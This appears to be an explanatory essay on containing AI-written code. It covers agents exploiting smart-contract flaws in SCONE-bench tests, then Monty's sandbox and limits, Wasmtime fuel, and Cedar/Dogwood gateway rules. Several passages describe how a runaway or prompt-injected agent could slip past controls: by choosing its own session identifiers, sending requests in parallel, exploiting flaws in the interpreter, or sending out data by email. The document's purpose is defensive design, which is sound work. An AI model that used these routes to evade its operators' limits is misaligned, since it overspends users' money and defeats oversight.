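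The search may become more profitable as models improve and get cheaper to run. Most of the money went on contracts where the agent found nothing, and an attacker could save some of it by choosing targets more carefully. Owners can run the same search on their own contracts before publishing them, at an average cost of $1.22 per contract.

One of the two flaws was in a function that was supposed only to calculate and report a user's expected rewards, but every call also credited the caller with tokens. The agent called it repeatedly and sold the tokens for about $2,500. Solidity's `view` keyword, which prevents a function from changing any stored value, would have prevented the loss, but Solidity doesn't require it and the programmer had left it out. A lower gas limit would only have forced the agent to spread its calls over more transactions, because the tokens from each call stayed in its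 account. An anonymous hacker later rescued the money at risk and returned it to its owners.

The other contract launched tokens for people and collected trading fees on their behalf. If a token's creator had not named a recipient for the fees, the contract sent them to whatever address the caller supplied. Xiao and colleagues could not find a way to contact the developer. Four days after the agent discovered the flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

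## Limits on code that language models write and run

In the SCONE-bench tests, AI agents wrote attack programs and ran them immediately on a private copy of a blockchain. Many AI products also run model-written code immediately, but for everyday tasks. The model writes a short program that calls several tools, such as a search service or a customer database, and an application runs it. According to Pydantic's *Monty*, this is often faster, cheaper and more reliable than having the model request one tool at a time.

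The computer that runs a model's program is called the host. Like an Ethereum node, it runs code that nobody has reviewed. The model may have made a mistake, or it may have read instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, which is known as prompt injection. Developers protect hosts by restricting the language and metering resources, usually together.

### A Python that can't reach anything

Monty is an interpreter for part of the Python language, made by the software company Pydantic for code written by AI. Pydantic's *Limitations* lists what Monty leaves out, including generators, metaclasses, the `del` statement and all third-party packages. Some features are unfinished, but Pydantic left out others on purpose, such as the modules for opening network connections and starting other programs.

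Monty keeps `for` and `while`, so `while True: pass` is a valid program that never ends. Bitcoin Script leaves out loops to make sure that every program stops, whereas Monty leaves out access to the host's files, network and other programs. Pydantic's *Security Model* describes this access as not blocked but absent, because the interpreter contains no instruction for it. (A program can read the clock and obtain random numbers unless the host prevents it.)

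A program needs some outside access to be useful, and the host provides it by supplying functions. When the program calls a supplied function such as `search`, Monty pauses the program, the host runs the search with its own full permissions, and the program continues with the result. Monty can't make a supplied function safe, so a host that supplies a function for fetching any web address gives the program network access.

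A common alternative is to run the code in a container, which isolates a whole operating environment. Pydantic measured 0.8 milliseconds to get a new Monty sandbox and 195 milliseconds to get a Docker container. The comparison favours Monty because it takes a ready-made worker process from a pool, while the container starts from nothing, but the difference is large enough to matter for programs of a few lines.

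As with Bitcoin in 2010, a flaw in the interpreter can defeat the protection. Pydantic offered a public reward for breaking out of Monty, and security researchers found a flaw that exposed a secret on the host.

### Monty's own meters

Because its programs can loop, Monty also needs limits on time and memory. Pydantic's *Resource Limits* gives an example that caps memory at 10 million bytes and running time at one second. Neither limit applies unless the host sets it.

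The memory limit handles sudden growth well. For example, the expression `'x' * 10**12` would produce a terabyte of text. Monty calculates the size and rejects the operation before reserving any memory, much as Bitcoin nodes would have to check an UPSHIFT before starting it.

The time limit is less exact. Monty reads the clock only at every 256th instruction, and a single instruction can do a lot of work. Pydantic's *Resource limits*, a more technical page with almost the same title, describes a bad case. Suppose a program starts with an empty item and repeats this line 50 times:

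`x = (x, x)`

Each round makes a pair that contains the previous item twice, so 50 rounds leave only 50 small pairs in memory. But if the program builds a second structure the same way and compares the two, Monty follows all 2^50 paths through them. The comparison would take days or weeks, and Monty does not check the elapsed time until it ends. The work in Ethereum's chain of 51 contracts grew by the same doubling.

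The host therefore has to kill the worker process from outside. The technical page lists only one deadline for this, `request_timeout`, which is off by default when the worker runs on the same machine. The general page also describes a backstop that automatically kills a worker about a second after it exceeds its time limit, if the host has set one. Setting both `request_timeout` and the time limit is the safe choice, and Pydantic recommends it for untrusted code.

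### Fuel

WebAssembly is a compact format for low-level code, and developers can translate programs from many languages into it. Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly, has an instruction counter called fuel. The host gives a program an amount of fuel, which the program uses up as it runs. The example in Wasmtime's *Interrupting Wasm Execution* starts with 10,000 units. When the fuel runs out, Wasmtime either ends the program or pauses it and lets the host resume or stop it.

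Fuel resembles gas but has much simpler rules for how much each instruction uses. Most instructions use one unit and a few use none, according to the documentation of Crabbox, another software project. A program run again with the same inputs and fuel always stops at the same instruction.

This precision slows programs down because Wasmtime has to keep count as they run. In a November 2025 discussion hosted by the Bytecode Alliance (2025), the group behind Wasmtime, a developer asked for a version that would total the charges for several instructions and deduct them together. Another participant suggested Wasmtime's second method, epochs.

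With epochs, the host increases a counter at regular intervals, for example once a second, and the program stops when the counter reaches the program's deadline. According to Wasmtime, this slows programs by around 10%, less than fuel does. But the same program may finish on one run and hit the deadline on the next, depending on how busy the computer is. This is acceptable on a single host, where nobody else has to get the same result, but Ethereum's nodes could not use such a limit.

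Neither method limits what the host does for the program. Crabbox notes that fuel does not count time spent in functions the host supplies. Yet these functions can send emails, spend money and keep the user waiting.

### A thousand searches

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to look up 1,000 suppliers, and the model writes this program:

```
results = []
for n in range(1000):
    hits = search(f'supplier {n}')
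    found = len(hits) > 0
    if found:
        best = hits[0]
    else:
        best = None
    results.append(best)
print(len(results))
```

Let each search cost $0.01 and take half a second. These figures are assumptions, and actual services charge different amounts. To count the instructions, take every loading or storing of a value, every calculation, every call and every jump as one step. A round in which the search finds something then takes 29 steps:

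| Part of the program | Steps |
|---|---|
| take the next number and store it | 2 |
| build the search text | 4 |
| load `search`, call it and store the answer | 3 |
| check whether the answer is empty and store the result | 6 |
| test `found` | 2 |
| pick the first hit, store it and skip the `else` part | 5 |
| add it to the list | 5 |
| discard nothing further and return to the top | 2 |

The last row covers the jump back to the top and the check for a next number. A thousand rounds take 29,000 steps, and even at a slow microsecond each they need only 29 milliseconds. The searches cost

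1,000 × $0.01 = $10

and take 1,000 × 0.5 = 500 seconds, or more than eight minutes. If an hour of processor time costs 5 cents, the bill for the searches is about 25 million times the bill for running the program.

An instruction counter barely registers the expensive part. Calling `search` is one step out of 29, just as reading another contract's code with EXTCODESIZE cost only 20 gas in 2016. The loop also gets past most of Monty's limits:

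| Limit | Example setting | What the loop uses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| running time for the whole program | 1 second | 0.029 seconds | continues |
| running time between two calls to the host | 1 second | about 0.00003 seconds | continues |
| `request_timeout`, which restarts after each call | 10 seconds | at most about half a second | continues |
| calls to the host | 1,000, the default | at least 1,001 | stops at the very end |

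Monty's clock pauses while the host works, so a host function that runs for a minute uses none of the program's time limit. The last limit, `max_suspensions`, caps how often the program can pause to ask the host for something. Looking up the name `search` counts as a pause too, so the program can make at most 999 searches, which cost $9.99 in total. These results follow from Pydantic's documentation and the assumed prices, not from a test.

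A ten-second deadline on the whole job, including waiting time, would stop this program after 20 searches and 20 cents of spending. But Monty also lets programs start many calls at once. If the model had written the program that way and the search service could keep up, all 1,000 searches might finish in about half a second and still cost $10.

### Charging for calls or counting them

One remedy is to charge for each outside call in the same units as the instructions. Suppose the host allows a million units and charges 10,000 for a search. Each round then uses 10,029 units, and 99 rounds use

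99 × 10,029 = 992,871.

About 7,100 units remain, too few for another search, so the host refuses the hundredth search before sending it. The user has spent 99 cents and waited just under 50 seconds. A program that makes no searches can still run a million steps. Wasmtime lets the host read and reset the remaining fuel, so a host could deduct fuel for each search, although Wasmtime's guide doesn't describe this.

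The host has to know the price of a call before the program makes it. This is difficult if the program calls another language model, because the price depends on the length of the answer. The host could set aside the highest possible price and return the unused part afterwards, as Ethereum does with a sender's gas.

The other remedy is to limit the number of calls. With `max_suspensions` at 50, the program can make at most 49 searches, which cost 49 cents in total. Monty also counts parallel calls, so a program cannot use them to get around the limit.

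A program can't ignore Monty's limit on calls either, because it can't catch the error for exceeding it. Python programs can catch most errors and carry on, so a loop could otherwise keep retrying a call that the host had rejected. In May, *pydantic-monty investigation* (Willison, 2026) listed limits on time, memory, allocations and recursion but none on calls, so Pydantic may have added this one later.

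Counting calls is simpler than charging for them, but cruder. A limit of 50 calls treats a one-cent search the same as a $500 purchase, and it would stop a harmless program that reads 60 small files through the host. Charging is better when calls differ greatly in price. The host can also use both, with a spending budget and a generous cap on calls in case it has set a price too low.

Both remedies depend on who keeps the count, because a Monty session's count of calls restarts from zero when a host saves the session and restores it later. A host that frequently does this needs to keep its own running total.

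A program can stay within either limit and still do harm with a single call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a program that is allowed to send email, which an attacker could use to send out private data in a plausible message. CaMeL, the defence the paper examines, also has models write their plans in restricted Python, but it tracks where each piece of data came from and checks this before every call.

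### Rules without loops

Companies with many agents often check tool calls at a gateway, a service between the agents and their tools. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers one that checks each call against rules written in Cedar, a policy language. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* advises treating the language model as "an untrusted actor".

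Cedar restricts the language of the rules that check a program's calls. The program that the model writes can contain any loop, but each call it makes has to pass a rule that is certain to finish. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) sets out the main part of the grammar. A rule permits or forbids an action based on conditions that can compare values, add and subtract them, multiply them by a fixed number, look for items in a set and choose between two cases. A rule can't loop freely, define a function or change stored data. Most operations take constant time, and those that go through a set take time proportional to its size.

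Like a Bitcoin script, a Cedar rule returns yes or no and stores nothing. This simplicity lets software analyse the rules for all possible requests at once. In tests by Cutler and colleagues, translating a question about rules into a mathematical formula and solving it took 75 milliseconds on average. AWS uses such analysis to find rules that can never apply, such as one that requires a customer to be both a gold and a platinum member.

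The analysis can't show whether a sensible-looking rule is the one its author wanted. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a rule that should limit refunds to "$500 or less", but the code reads `amount < 500` and rejects a refund of exactly $500. The mistake is harmless here, but like Moonwell's missing multiplication, it leaves a program that runs without errors and gives the wrong answer.

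Cedar has no memory, so it can't stop a loop. An agent could issue 1,000 refunds of $499 each, and every one would pass, for a total of $499,000. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) gives a similar hypothetical scenario in which a runaway agent makes dozens of trades and exceeds its risk limit, although each trade is allowed by itself.

AWS therefore added a second language, Dogwood, which accepts every Cedar rule and also allows rules that depend on earlier actions. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a Dogwood rule can count actions or add up amounts over up to 24 hours. A company could allow at most 50 searches an hour, or $5,000 in refunds a day.

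Rules that depend on past actions are harder to enforce. The search count covers one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. If an agent could choose its own identifiers, it could get around a limit of 50 searches per session by splitting 1,000 searches across 20 sessions, so the host has to assign the identifiers.

The gateway records an action's response only when the action is complete, and AWS advises developers to wait for it before sending a request that depends on it. If an agent sent ten refunds at once, a rule that added up only completed refunds might approve all ten, because none would be on record yet. This example is an inference from the documentation. A rule that counted requests instead of responses might avoid the problem. The DAO lost its money through a similar delay between paying and updating the records.

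AWS also offers limits per user. *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* (2026) describes caps on requests per minute, which slow spending but, unlike a budget, don't limit the total. With a cap of ten a minute, the thousand searches would take 100 minutes, which gives someone time to notice the loop, but they would still cost $10 if nobody did.

### What changes without a blockchain

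On Ethereum, the price of gas discourages people from sending endless loops. A language model has no money of its own, and its operator pays for the computer and the searches. The charge of 10,000 units per search therefore limits the model's code only by using up its budget. An operator could tell the model what searches cost and ask it to be economical, but can't rely on it to comply, especially when someone else has planted instructions in what the model reads.

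The host can change the amount it deducts for each operation more easily than Ethereum's developers can, because they have to consider contracts that people published years ago, while most model-written programs run once. If searches become more expensive, the host can deduct more for each one without breaking earlier programs. Programs in Monty also can't read their remaining budget, so they can't base calculations on it the way some Ethereum contracts use remaining gas. A limit that is too low can still stop a useful program, but the model can write another.

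Programs still in progress are an exception. Monty can save a paused program and continue it later, and the saved copy keeps its time limit and the time already used. When a company changes its Dogwood rules, the gateway ends open sessions because their history no longer matches the rules, and the agent has to start a new session with an empty history. These problems last only as long as a session.

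The host is worse off when a program stops halfway, because it can't undo every change as the EVM does. It can discard the program's memory, which Pydantic recommends after a time or memory limit, but it can't take back a search it has paid for or an email it has sent. Suppose a program moves $300 between two accounts with these calls:

`withdraw('A', 300)`

`deposit('B', 300)`

Suppose a program withdraws money from account A in one call and deposits it in account B in a second. If the program reaches its limit after the first call, the money leaves account A but never arrives in account B. The host can prevent this by supplying a single `transfer` function that completes both steps or neither.

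The host could also refuse a program before the first call if it knew how many calls the program might make. *Operationalizing CaMeL* proposes replacing restricted Python with a special language that has only bounded loops, because Python's flexibility makes programs hard to analyse in advance. For the thousand searches, the host could then multiply the loop's maximum by the price per search, get $10, and ask the user before spending anything. The language is only a proposal, and using it to predict bills would be a further step. As in Simplicity, the calculation would cover the worst case. A program that searches until it finds a suitable supplier would need a maximum number of attempts, and the user would have to approve the cost of all of them, even though the first search might succeed.
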